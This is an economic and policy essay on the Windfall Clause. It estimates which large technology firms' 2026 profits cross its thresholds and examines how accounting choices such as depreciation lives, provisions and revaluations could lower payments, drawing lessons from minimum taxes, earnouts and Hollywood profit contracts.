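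*The Windfall Clause* argues that it might be acceptable for the clause to reduce innovation somewhat, because firms don't bear all the harm their products can cause and the public has paid for much of the basic research behind AI. But the payment depends on profit, not harm, so a careful firm and a reckless one with the same profit would owe the same amount.

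## Whether any firm will cross the thresholds

How much a signatory gives up depends mainly on how likely it is to earn enough to owe anything, and that likelihood has risen a good deal since 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues could then name only one company above the first threshold of 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), the oil producer Saudi Aramco. By late 2026, at least four technology companies had also passed it. All are still far below the windfall threshold of 1%, but NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, is on course to roughly double its share of GWP in one year.

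### The 2018 placements

O'Keefe and colleagues describe Apple's 2018 profit of $59.5 billion as approximately 0.06% of GWP. Their own GWP figure of $85.791 trillion gives 0.069%, which rounds to 0.07%.

That profit is after tax, as is the $111 billion given for Aramco, but the clause counts profit before tax. Apple earned about $72.9 billion before tax that year, or 0.085% of GWP, still below the first threshold. The error matters more for Aramco, because Saudi Arabia taxes oil profits heavily. Aramco's pre-tax profit was roughly $213 billion, or 0.25% of GWP. If the company had signed the clause, it would have owed about $1.3 billion under the 2020 schedule, not $250 million.

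### Four technology firms above 0.1%

The next table applies the schedule to four companies' profit before tax in their latest full financial year. It uses a GWP of $118.35 trillion for 2025 and $128 trillion for 2026. Where a company's financial year spans both, it uses an average weighted by the number of months in each.

| Firm | Financial year ending | Profit before tax | Share of GWP | Payment under the 2020 schedule |
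|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2026 | $165.9 billion | 0.135% | $428 million |
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $158.8 billion | 0.134% | $405 million |
| Apple | September 2026 | about $153 billion | 0.122% | about $280 million |
| NVIDIA | January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.119% | $223 million |

Three of the profit figures come from company accounts: Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) and the annual results of NVIDIA (2026). Apple's is an estimate. Apple (2026) announced revenue of $479 billion, and Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) gives net income of $132.2 billion, but neither gives yearly profit before tax. The estimate assumes that Apple's net income was 86% of its operating income for the whole year, as it was in the final quarter. Apple crosses the threshold even without this assumption, because its after-tax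 profit exceeds the $125.6 billion it needed.

The four payments would total about $1.3 billion a year, but none of these firms has signed a windfall clause. The payments are also small compared with ordinary corporate giving. Microsoft would owe 0.26% of its profit, about a quarter of the share that a typical Fortune 500 company donates.

Aramco is very probably still above the threshold too. It pays about half its profit in tax, so a profit of $118 billion before tax would leave it with about $60 billion, and it made more than $100 billion after tax in every year from 2021 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known firms that specialise in building AI models, would owe nothing because both made losses in 2025.

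Part of the four firms' profit comes from gains on investments rather than from customers. Alphabet's figure includes $24.1 billion of net gains on shares it owns, mostly in private companies, and most of these gains are on shares it has not sold. NVIDIA's includes $8.9 billion of similar gains. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added $5.0 billion to its after-tax profit, and Microsoft booked another $3.2 billion in its final quarter on its investment in Anthropic. A developer that loses money can therefore help push its investors over the threshold if its valuation rises.

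The firms would still cross the threshold on operating income alone, which excludes investment gains and interest, but their payments would be smaller. Microsoft would owe $321 million, NVIDIA $112 million and Alphabet $107 million.

### Which of these profits come from AI

NVIDIA is the clearest case. Data center sales made up $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, and most of the demand behind those sales comes from AI.

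Alphabet, by contrast, earns most of its profit from Google Services, a division that gets most of its revenue from advertising. Google Services made $139.4 billion of operating income in 2025, while the cloud business made $13.9 billion. Alphabet also had $16.8 billion of costs that it did not assign to any division, primarily for shared AI research and development. AI no doubt helps sell advertisements and cloud services, but model development appears in the accounts mainly as an expense. iPhones brought in half of Apple's revenue in its latest quarter. Microsoft's reliance on AI falls somewhere between Apple's and NVIDIA's. Revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026 and grew 43% in the final quarter, but Microsoft does not report how much of its profit comes from AI.

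The firms that specialise in models are losing money, while a chip supplier earns a margin of about 60%. Developers spend much of what they raise from investors and customers on computing power, and that spending becomes revenue for cloud companies and chip makers. A windfall clause signed only by model developers would have collected nothing so far from the AI boom.

Accounting rules add to the suppliers' lead. When a cloud company buys a server, the seller records the sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 but recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation. While investment is growing fast, buyers and sellers together report higher profits than they will once spending levels off and depreciation catches up.

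### NVIDIA's current year

NVIDIA's results since January suggest the table already understates its position. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, up from $63.7 billion in the previous quarter and $36.0 billion a year earlier. For the following quarter, the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion, a gross margin of 71% to 72%, and operating expenses of about $11 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That implies operating income of roughly $82 billion.

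NVIDIA's February forecast for the first quarter implies about another $51 billion. That would bring the four-quarter total to about $274 billion, or 0.21% of GWP, compared with 0.11% for operating income the year before. NVIDIA would owe about $1.5 billion on that total, more than the four firms in the table combined.

Profits have quickly approached one proposed threshold. *The Intelligence Dividend*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes a modified windfall clause that starts at 0.25% of GWP. It puts that at about $275 billion a year, roughly triple the profit of the most profitable companies in history. On current figures, 0.25% of GWP is closer to $320 billion. NVIDIA's profit for the latest quarter, multiplied by four, is $310 billion, only a few percent below that threshold.

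The same forecast also gives a reason for caution about assuming that profit will keep doubling. NVIDIA expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8%, and the coming quarter has an extra week. Forecast operating income per week is about the same as in the previous quarter, although one flat quarter is weak evidence.

### What a profit of 1% of GWP requires

At the 2025 level of GWP, the windfall threshold is a profit of $1.18 trillion. A firm that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit would need sales of $5.9 trillion, about 12 times what Apple sold in its record year. At a margin of 60%, it would need about $2.0 trillion, or four times Apple's sales. The higher margin is plausible at a large scale, since NVIDIA had an operating margin of 60% in its last full year and 67% in its latest quarter. Microsoft's was 47% and Alphabet's 32%.

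NVIDIA's difficulty is finding enough customers. At a 67% margin, it would need about $1.9 trillion in sales to make a profit of 1% of this year's GWP. That is roughly 21 times Alphabet's capital spending in 2025. Buyers can borrow to spend that much for a few years in the hope of future revenue, but eventually their own customers have to pay for it.

Those customers would mostly be employers, so the profit can be compared with wages. Labour income, including that of the self-employed, makes up roughly half of GWP, or about $59 trillion in 2025. Suppose an AI firm charges $20,000 for work that used to cost $100,000 in wages and keeps 60% of its revenue as profit. It then earns $12,000 for every $100,000 of wages it replaces. To earn $1.18 trillion, it would have to replace about $10 trillion of wages, a sixth of the world total.

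The table gives that share for other prices and margins, with GWP and the total wage bill held fixed.

| Price of the AI, as a share of the wages it replaces | World wages replaced at a 20% margin | World wages replaced at a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 100% | 33% |
| 5% | impossible | 67% |

Whether a firm reaches the windfall threshold depends as much on the price it can charge as on its technology. A firm with no real competitors could charge nearly as much as the workers it replaced were paid, and could reach the threshold by automating a thirtieth of the world's paid work. If competition cut the price to a tenth of the old wage and the profit margin to 20%, the firm would have to automate all paid work to reach it.

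AI can also do work that nobody was paid to do before, such as finding a drug that no laboratory had time to look for. This would reduce the share of existing jobs a firm had to replace to cross a threshold. But buyers would still have to pay for the new work, and the table gives a rough idea of how much they would have to spend.

### How many years it would take

The time a firm needs depends on how much faster its profit grows than the world economy:

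years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ ln((1 + profit growth) ÷ (1 + GWP growth))

The second logarithm measures how fast the firm's share of GWP rises each year. If profit grows 30% and GWP grows 5%, the share rises by about 24%. The table uses GWP growth of 5% a year, close to the International Monetary Fund's projection before adjusting for inflation. Microsoft starts at its latest share, 0.135%, and NVIDIA starts at 0.21%, the share its operating income should reach this financial year.

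| Yearly profit growth | Microsoft, to 1% | NVIDIA, to 1% | Any firm, from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 years | 33 years | 49 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 100% | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years |

Recent growth rates span almost this whole range. Apple's net income rose 18% in its latest financial year. Alphabet's operating income rose 15%, and at that pace it would reach 1% of GWP in about 22 years. Microsoft's rose 21%, which would take it there in 14 years. NVIDIA's rose 60% last year and should rise about 110% this year.

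Pre-tax profit grew faster, by 33% at Alphabet and 34% at Microsoft, because it includes the investment gains. Operating income is the safer starting point, because a stake in another company cannot keep rising by tens of billions of dollars a year unless investors expect that company to make large profits eventually.

Fast-growing firms usually slow down as they get bigger, but the table's figures are calculated without any slowdown. To reach 1% of GWP in 2035, NVIDIA's profit would have to grow by about 25% a year for nine years, to about $2 trillion. That rate is much lower than its recent growth, but few firms of any size have sustained it for nine years, and none has done so starting from a profit of more than $200 billion.

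Faster economic growth can delay the date a firm crosses a threshold, because the threshold rises with GWP. If AI raised GWP growth to 20% a year and NVIDIA's profit grew 30% a year, its profit would take 19 years to reach 1% of GWP instead of seven.

### The 10% bracket

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that any signatory will earn profits of more than 10% of GWP, partly because they think that even a firm with an unusually high margin of 20% would need at least half of all revenue in the world. The share would be smaller than that, because GWP leaves out sales between businesses. If the combined sales of all firms are about twice GWP, which is a reasonable rough figure, the firm would need about a quarter of the world's revenue at a 20% margin and about 8% at a 60% margin.

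So the revenue argument is weaker than they suggest, particularly now that NVIDIA, a very large firm, has earned three times the margin they call unusually high. Their conclusion still holds for other reasons. A profit of 10% of GWP would be $12.8 trillion at this year's level, or 39% of US output. To earn that much, an AI firm that charged half the old wage and kept 60% of its revenue as profit would have to replace two-thirds of the world's paid work. If it charged a fifth of the old wage, it would fall short even if it replaced all paid work.

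Only a firm with little competition across much of the economy, or one that created a great deal of new output and kept much of its value, could reach the 50% bracket. That rate would therefore have almost no effect on what a clause collects in any future that resembles the present.

### How much of the value innovators keep

History gives some reason to expect that AI firms will keep only a small part of the wealth they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers received nearly all the rest of the value. At that rate, an AI firm would have to create about $54 trillion of value a year, or 45% of GWP, to earn $1.18 trillion.

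That comparison is too strict. Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and some firms kept far more than 2.2%. It also counts only the profit from innovation above a normal return on capital, whereas a windfall clause counts all profit. AI needs enormous amounts of equipment, and owners of equipment expect a return even in competitive markets. A firm that earned an ordinary 10% on assets of $11.8 trillion would reach the windfall threshold without any special advantage. Microsoft had total assets of $758 billion in June 2026, about a fifteenth of that, but its property and equipment had grown by 53% in a year.

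Prices for AI are falling. NVIDIA reports that companies that run AI models for customers have cut their costs to as little as a tenth by using open-source models on its recent Blackwell chips. It expects its next generation of chips, Rubin, to cut the cost per token, the small unit of text these companies use to measure usage, to as little as a tenth again. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers of closed models can charge, at least for tasks that the open ones do well enough.

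Cheap models are much less of a threat to chip sellers. NVIDIA's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so usage must have grown fast enough to outweigh the lower cost of each unit. The company benefits when models are cheap and plentiful. It publishes open models itself and has announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Competition among developers can therefore shift some profit to chip suppliers instead of passing all of it to customers.

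NVIDIA's margin could also fall. A gross margin of 75% encourages competition, including from its largest customers, some of which design their own chips. The only sign in the accounts so far that this is happening on a large scale is the slightly lower margin in the latest forecast, which could have other causes.

### Why AI might be different

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why AI could concentrate profit more than earlier technologies did. Once a firm has built a system, serving another customer costs relatively little, which favours whichever firm is already largest. An AI system may also apply what it has learned in one field to another. A company that combines data and tasks from many fields could then outdo specialists in each, and a single firm might lead in medicine, law and logistics at once, a wider reach than any oil company or car maker has had.

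They also give reasons why no firm might grow that large. If skills prove hard to transfer between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one firm that dominates them all. Systems that learn from less data would reduce the advantage of owning a lot of it, and privacy laws could have a similar effect. They note that economists are far from agreement on how the industry will develop.

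The first of these points has held up least well, because AI models still take so much computing power to run that serving another customer isn't nearly free, whereas for most software it is. Chip makers and cloud companies therefore receive a larger share of the income than the paper's description of a dominant developer would suggest. But the need for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment also makes it harder for new competitors to enter.

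A separate question is whether the owners of AI will receive a growing share of all income. O'Keefe and colleagues explain in a footnote that this depends on whether the elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure how easily employers can replace human work with automated work, is above or below 1.

- Below 1, human and automated work complement each other. The tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, so wages rise even as automation spreads.
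- Above 1, employers can simply switch to the automated kind. The share of income that goes to wages falls, and the share that goes to owners of capital rises.

Models of explosive growth usually depend on something like the second case, in which AI can eventually do nearly everything. Total profit could then reach well over half of GWP, and a firm that collected a fiftieth of it would be at the windfall threshold. But these models describe only the income of capital in general, not whether it goes to one company, to thousands, or to landowners and electricity producers who own what AI needs most.

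### What forecasters have said

There seems to be no published forecast of how likely any firm is to earn 1% of GWP, or when. The Metaculus question by AABoyles concerned only whether a major AI company would sign a windfall clause. The World Bank (2026) has modelled a scenario in which AI significantly changes the path of global growth, but it calls AI's impact highly uncertain. Global growth is also weak evidence of how much profit one firm will make.

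The closest thing to a forecast is an assumption in the 2020 calculation of the cost of signing, which gives a firm a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and do not claim that $5 trillion is plausible. They answer the objection that no firm will ever owe a serious amount by saying they designed the clause for an unlikely case and other policies should deal with other cases.

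A 1% chance may still be generous for an ordinary AI company, but it now looks too low for today's largest suppliers. The $5 trillion would be about 1.9% of GWP in the 2020 example, and NVIDIA would reach that share in 2060 if its profit grew by 12% a year before adjusting for inflation. Very few companies sustain such growth for 34 years, and many leading technology firms of the past have shrunk or disappeared sooner. Even so, a 1% chance is hard to defend for a firm whose profit has already risen from 0.1% to 0.2% of GWP in about a year.

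Four of the firms a campaign would most want to sign already exceed the lower threshold and would start paying at once. Their directors could no longer tell shareholders that the clause costs nothing today, and the proposal would lose one of its original attractions, which was that firms could agree to it while every payment was still hypothetical. The sums are small enough that this should not stop them from signing.

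### One firm or ten

Even if AI produced enormous profits, the total payment would depend heavily on how many firms shared them. A single signatory with a profit of 9% of GWP would owe 1.609% of GWP. Ten independent signatories with profits of 0.9% each would owe 0.08% in total, a twentieth as much on the same combined profit. The table gives the cases in between, with dollar amounts based on 2025 GWP.

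| Number of equal firms | Profit of each (% of GWP) | Total payment (% of GWP) | Total payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.609 | $1,904 billion |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.418 | $1,678 billion |
| 3 | 3 | 1.227 | $1,452 billion |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.654 | $774 billion |
| 9 | 1 | 0.081 | $96 billion |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.080 | $95 billion |

Each additional firm, up to nine, reduces the total by 0.191% of GWP, or about $226 billion. Every firm pays almost nothing on its first 1% of GWP in profits, so the distributor loses the difference between the 20% rate and the token rate on that 1%. With 90 firms at 0.1% each, the total would be zero. The firms in this example are separate companies, so a rule against deliberately splitting a company would not change the result.

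Profits today look much closer to being split among ten firms than concentrated in one. Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and NVIDIA together earn about $620 billion before tax, roughly half of the windfall threshold. A single company with those profits would owe about $5 billion a year, compared with a total of $1.3 billion for the four separately.

The number of companies along the supply chain matters in the same way. Suppose AI services yield profits totaling 2.7% of GWP, split equally among a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer. If all three have signed, they owe about $28 billion in total. If one signatory makes the chips, runs the data centers and builds the models, it owes about $413 billion. Alphabet already does much of this itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their computing power from others. The amount owed could therefore differ almost fifteenfold between two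 industries that sell the same services at the same prices and put the same number of people out of work.

O'Keefe and colleagues could reasonably answer that they intended this, since they worry most about wealth in very few hands. Ten firms have more shareholders than one, and each faces more rivals and has less political power. They would probably also compete on price, which would keep their combined profit below 9% of GWP and leave the difference with customers. But lower prices help people in proportion to what they can afford to buy. Someone who has lost a job to AI gains less from lower prices than an employer who has cut its wage bill, and receives hardly anything from the clause.

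## Avoiding the trigger through accounting

A signatory can lower its reported profit without losing sales or spending more, because many of the costs in its accounts are estimates. O'Keefe and colleagues deal mainly with cruder ways of avoiding payment, such as paying out profit as dividends before the distributor can collect. They answer that this would be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only from the surplus left after allowing for its debts, including a binding windfall obligation. They accept that other loopholes probably remain, and accounting estimates are among the largest.

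### Three profit figures for one quarter

Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the prospectus for its planned share sale, as amended on November 2, 2026, shows how widely profit figures for one business can differ. Third-quarter revenue was about $17.0 billion. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) reports an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion, and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. The table adds the first half of the year, with the adjusted figure from Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and the losses from Rijo (2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

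| Measure | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | $1.6 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| Operating income | −$0.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net income | −$80.7 billion | −$23.3 billion |

The adjusted figure leaves out stock pay and some other costs, including $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations. Operating income includes those costs. Net income also includes the effects of financing. Most of the net loss came from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over become more valuable, and it records the increase as a loss.

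So Anthropic reported a huge loss largely because investors thought it was worth more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the notes have effectively been converted already. The charge matters to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company, but it is not a cost of running the business. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, according to Tully.

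### Which figure the clause should use

The 2020 definition, income before income taxes, would include the charge on the notes. A loss-making company usually owes little income tax, so Anthropic's result before tax was probably close to its net loss. Anthropic would owe no windfall payment on any of these figures, but a similar charge could reduce a larger signatory's payment. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives an accounting adjustment of $94 billion for the first nine months of the year. A charge of that size would cut the payment of a firm in the 20% bracket by $18.8 billion, provided the firm's profit stayed above the windfall threshold.

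The same revaluation can raise another company's profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon recorded in one quarter, primarily on its Anthropic shares, and the matching charge at Anthropic. If both companies had signed the clause and only Amazon earned enough to owe anything, the gain would increase the amount the distributor received. If only Anthropic earned enough, the charge would reduce that amount.

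Operating income is a better starting point than income before tax because it excludes both entries. Using it would also stop a signatory from reducing its profit by borrowing heavily and deducting the interest. But a firm whose profit came from owning shares in the winning AI company might then owe nothing. The contract could close most of that gap by adding dividends and gains from shares the firm sells to operating income. The firm could still delay payment for years by holding on to its best investments.

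Adjusted profit is a weaker basis because companies decide which costs to leave out. The clause should still copy one of these adjustments by excluding the donation charge. If a signatory in the 20% bracket could count its other gifts as a cost, each dollar it gave to a cause of its own choosing would reduce its payment to the distributor by 20 cents.

### The choices and their direction

Even operating income depends on accounting judgment. The table lists the main choices that would lower it. It also includes revaluations, which matter more if the clause uses profit before tax.

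| Item | What lowers this year's profit | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | Assuming a shorter working life | Later years bear less of the cost |
| Stock pay | Putting a higher value on new share options | The extra cost normally stays in the accounts |
| Research | Treating spending as research instead of equipment or software | Later years bear none of the cost |
| Provisions | Expecting to lose more in lawsuits or refunds | Profit rises if the final bill is smaller |
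| Revaluations | Writing down assets or recording a higher value for notes the firm has issued | A sale at a better price, or a fall in the notes' value, brings profit back |

Servers probably matter most for an AI firm, because their yearly depreciation depends on how long the firm expects to use them. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which has yearly depreciation of $10,000 if its expected life is four years and $5,000 if the same chip is expected to last eight.

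Large technology companies have mostly lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment, which raises reported profit. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds that they commonly used three or four years for servers and now use five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because a company that plans to replace its machines sooner can properly use a shorter life than its rival, and one that assumes too long a life will eventually have to record the missing cost. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

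Cooper's defence of long asset lives would work just as well for short ones. A signatory could switch from six years to four on the grounds that AI chips go out of date quickly, and it would be hard to contradict. Suppose its spending on servers has grown by 50% a year and reaches $400 billion this year. This year's depreciation is about $182 billion with a six-year life and about $241 billion with a four-year life. If the firm is in the 20% bracket, the shorter life reduces what it owes the distributor by about $12 billion. The gap in depreciation closes only when spending stops growing.

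A sudden change in the planned life has a larger effect, because companies spread the remaining cost over the new remaining life without restating past years. Suppose a fleet cost $600 billion and is halfway through a planned life of six years. The firm still has $300 billion to charge, at $100 billion a year. If it now expects the fleet to last only one more year, it charges the whole $300 billion this year, which is $200 billion more than planned. At the 20% rate, that cuts this year's payment by $40 billion. Profit over the next two years is then $200 billion higher in total than planned, and the distributor gets the $40 billion back if the 20% rate still applies. If profit has fallen into the 1% bracket, the distributor gets back only $2 billion.

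A signatory could also move profit out of a windfall year through provisions, which are allowances for bills it expects to pay. It might set aside $50 billion for copyright claims in a windfall year, reducing its payment under the clause by $10 billion. If it then settled for almost nothing in a poor year, the released money would add $500 million to that year's payment. American rules require a loss to be probable and reasonably estimable before a company records it, but lawyers can disagree widely about a case that has not reached trial.

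Stock pay is harder to classify. It takes no cash from the firm, but it transfers part of the company to its staff, so treating it as a cost is reasonable. However, a founder or a small group of executives could receive an enormous award that also reduced the payment to the distributor. A clause meant to limit concentrated wealth could cap how much stock pay counts as a cost for any one person.

Companies can have a financial reason to label spending as research. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) describes New York Times reporting that Meta called its AI data centres "pilot models" to claim a research tax credit worth $3.9 billion in 2025. Meta responds that the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). Tax and accounting rules use different tests, so Meta may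 be right to treat a building as an experiment for tax while giving its servers a working life of five and a half years in its accounts. Still, each position was worth money to the company. A signatory that could label data centres as research in its accounts would deduct their cost at once.

### High profit for investors, low profit for the distributor

Companies normally want to report high profits, which gives the distributor some protection. Suppose investors value a firm at 25 times its profit after a 21% tax. If its pre-tax profit fell by one dollar and investors thought the fall was permanent, the firm would lose about $20 of market value to save 20 cents under the clause in the 20% bracket, or one cent in the 1% bracket.

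Some companies have paid tax on profits they invented. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004), in *How Much Will Firms Pay for Earnings That Do Not Exist?*, studied 27 companies accused of accounting fraud. Together they had overstated their earnings by about $3.4 billion and paid about $320 million in tax on the overstatement. These firms were hardly typical, but they show that companies can want to impress investors enough to pay nearly 10 cents in tax on each dollar of false earnings.

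The protection is much weaker for costs that investors ignore. Few people buying Anthropic's shares would treat the charge on its notes as a sign of a failing business, and the company also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes its other non-cash costs. A signatory could similarly record a large one-off write-down in its official accounts and give shareholders an adjusted profit that excludes it. It would lose little or no market value and keep the whole saving.

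The motive to report low profit should therefore outweigh the motive to report high profit when a firm is above the windfall threshold and can explain the cost away, especially if founders control the votes and the firm no longer needs outside money. Most AI developers today have almost the opposite incentives, because they are preparing to sell shares and their profit is far below the threshold. Their present accounts are therefore a poor guide to how they would report profit once the 20% rate applied.

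### Smoothing profit between years

A signatory can also save money by moving profit from one year to another, even if its total profit never changes. A firm that earns 3% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.409% of GWP. A firm that earns 1.5% in each year owes 0.109% twice, or 0.218% in total. At the 2025 level of GWP, the first firm owes $484 billion and the second owes $258 billion.

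The steady firm benefits twice from the low rate on the first 1% of GWP. A firm that could spread the same profit over three years, at 1% of GWP each year, would owe only $32 billion. Few companies could shift that much profit through estimates alone, but the potential saving is very large.

Fairness is another reason to average profits, because the schedule treats honest firms with uneven profits harshly. The parties could apply the brackets to a firm's average proportional profits over the last three years. Moving profit between neighbouring years would then make little difference. But the distributor would lose most of the money from a short spike and collect less while a firm was growing quickly. If a firm's profit went from 0.75% to 1.5% to 3% of GWP, its average would be 1.75%, and it would owe $188 billion in the third year instead of $484 billion.

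In 1939 the economist William Vickrey proposed a more exact method for income tax. Each year, the taxpayer would calculate the tax due on all income since the start of the averaging period as if that income had arrived evenly, then subtract the tax already paid, with interest. The year in which income was reported would hardly affect the total tax. A windfall clause could use this method over perhaps five or ten years, though outsiders would find the calculation much harder to check than a yearly one. A firm that really earned its profit evenly over the period would still owe no more than under a yearly calculation.

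Whether a firm can carry losses forward is a separate question. Suppose a firm loses 1% of GWP while building its systems and earns 3% the next year. Under the 2020 schedule, it owes 0.409% of GWP. If it can subtract the earlier loss, it owes 0.209%. Allowing the deduction seems fair when the firm spent the money on work that later produced the profit, and the clause would then discourage investment less.

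If losses carry forward, the definition of profit matters even more, because a paper loss could reduce payments in later years. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. If it had signed a clause that carried such losses forward, it could later cut its payments in the 20% bracket by about $21 billion. Its operating losses over the same months were about $1.3 billion, which would save it only about $250 million. A clause that allows carryforwards should exclude revaluations from the start.

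### Minimum taxes based on reported profit

The closest public equivalents of the trigger are two attempts by governments to tax large American companies on the profit they report to shareholders. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 included a 20% minimum tax for corporations. From 1987 to 1989, if a company reported more profit to shareholders than it had under the minimum tax's other rules, the law added half the excess to its taxable amount. For a company that owed the minimum tax, each extra dollar of reported profit therefore added 10 cents of tax.

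*Earnings Management and the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (Boynton, Dobbins and Plesko, 1992) found signs that companies likely to owe the tax had used accounting estimates to lower their 1987 profit, mostly among smaller firms. Several other studies from the period reached similar conclusions. But *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management* (Choi, Gramlich and Thomas, 2001) reviewed this research and argued that problems of method could explain much of the apparent effect. It is hard to tell a company that lowered its profit on purpose from one that had a bad year.

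The evidence for manipulation is suggestive but not strong. The clause would charge twice as much per dollar as the 1987 rule in the 20% bracket and five times as much in the top one, which should produce a stronger response. But companies in 1987 knew that the rule was temporary, which gave them an extra reason to delay profit that a permanent clause would not.

Congress tried again in 2022 with a 15% minimum tax on companies whose adjusted book profit averages more than $1 billion over three years. Its staff expected the tax to affect about 150 companies a year and raise $222 billion over a decade. The law adjusts book profit by replacing the company's own depreciation of equipment with the tax code's. It also lets companies carry losses forward indefinitely but use them against only 80% of a year's profit.

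Revaluing assets could still make a company liable for the 2022 tax. Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, had warned that it might owe the tax on gains from coins it had not sold. In September 2025 the Treasury allowed companies to exclude such unrealised gains and losses, and Strategy announced that it no longer expected to owe tax on them. There is still little evidence on whether companies have changed their accounts to escape the tax.

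A private contract can copy the fixed depreciation and the three-year test, but the parties wouldn't have the Treasury's power to change the rules when a problem appears. Congress dropped the first book-profit rule after three years, whereas any amendment to the contract would need the signatory's agreement, and by then the signatory might have hundreds of billions of dollars to lose. The distributor would also lack a tax inspector's powers unless the contract gave it similar ones.

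### Earnouts and film profits

Private contracts based on profit have a worse record. When a buyer and seller can't agree on what a company is worth, they may use an earnout, in which the buyer pays more later if the business meets targets. By then the buyer usually runs the business and keeps its books, as a signatory would under a windfall clause. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after deals close, found in a 2023 study that, outside the life sciences, sellers received about 21 cents of each dollar they could have earned. Sellers tend to be hopeful about their own companies, and many targets were probably too high, so the shortfall doesn't show that buyers cheated them.

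The court cases are more useful for drafting. In 2009 the defence contractor Qinetiq bought Cyveillance, a cybersecurity company, for $40 million, plus up to another $40 million if revenue grew enough. The contract barred Qinetiq from acting with the intent of reducing the later payment. Revenue fell short, the sellers sued, and in 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Qinetiq. The sellers had to show that Qinetiq had made a business decision at least partly to reduce the payment, not just that the decision would predictably reduce it. The court also refused to use a general duty of good faith to give the sellers protection they had failed to obtain in the contract.

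Hollywood writers and producers have long accepted a share of a film's "net profits", which the studio calculates under a definition in the contract. The humorist Art Buchwald had such a share in *Coming to America* (1988), which took more than $280 million at cinemas worldwide. Paramount's accounts showed no net profit, because the studio had deducted fixed percentages for overhead and advertising that were not tied to what it had spent. A Los Angeles judge found parts of the contract too unfair to enforce, and in 1992 awarded Buchwald $150,000 and the producer Alain Bernheim $750,000. A Warner Bros. accounting statement that leaked in 2010 showed a $167 million loss on a 2007 Harry Potter film, though it was one of the most popular films of its year.

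In *Profit-Sharing Contracts in Hollywood*, Mark Weinstein (1998) defends such contracts, arguing that "net profits" is a defined payment that was never meant to equal a studio's economic profit. People with more bargaining power ask for a share of the film's gross receipts instead. This is a good reason not to call the studios' accounts fraudulent, but it gives a distributor little reassurance, because the studios wrote the definition themselves and so rarely had to break their contracts.

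A windfall clause has a clear advantage over film contracts because the 2020 definition relies on published financial statements, which the signatory must also show to investors and regulators, rather than on accounts prepared for one payee. Each adjustment that improves the definition slightly weakens this advantage, and a signatory would probably write the first draft. The windfall's distributor may not exist yet, or may be too eager for a famous firm's signature to argue about how many years the firm takes to depreciate its servers.

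### Remedies

The parties can start by naming an accounting standard, because a signatory free to switch could pick whichever one gave it the lower profit that year. International rules require a company to depreciate the significant parts of a large asset separately. American rules do not, and Cooper thinks the early depreciation of AI infrastructure may be too low as a result. International rules also make companies treat some development spending as an asset, while American rules generally count it as an immediate cost. Under international rules, the first difference would tend to lower an AI firm's early profit and the second would tend to raise it.

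Accounting standards also change. Many loan agreements deal with this by freezing the rules in force at signing. That is practical for a five-year loan, but over thirty years the signatory would have to keep a second set of books under rules that few working accountants had used. A better clause would follow the current standard and fix only the items most open to abuse. For example, it could require the firm to depreciate all servers over five years, leave out revaluations, and count a legal bill only when it pays it. A five-year life would be wrong for some servers, but neither party could adjust it later to suit itself.

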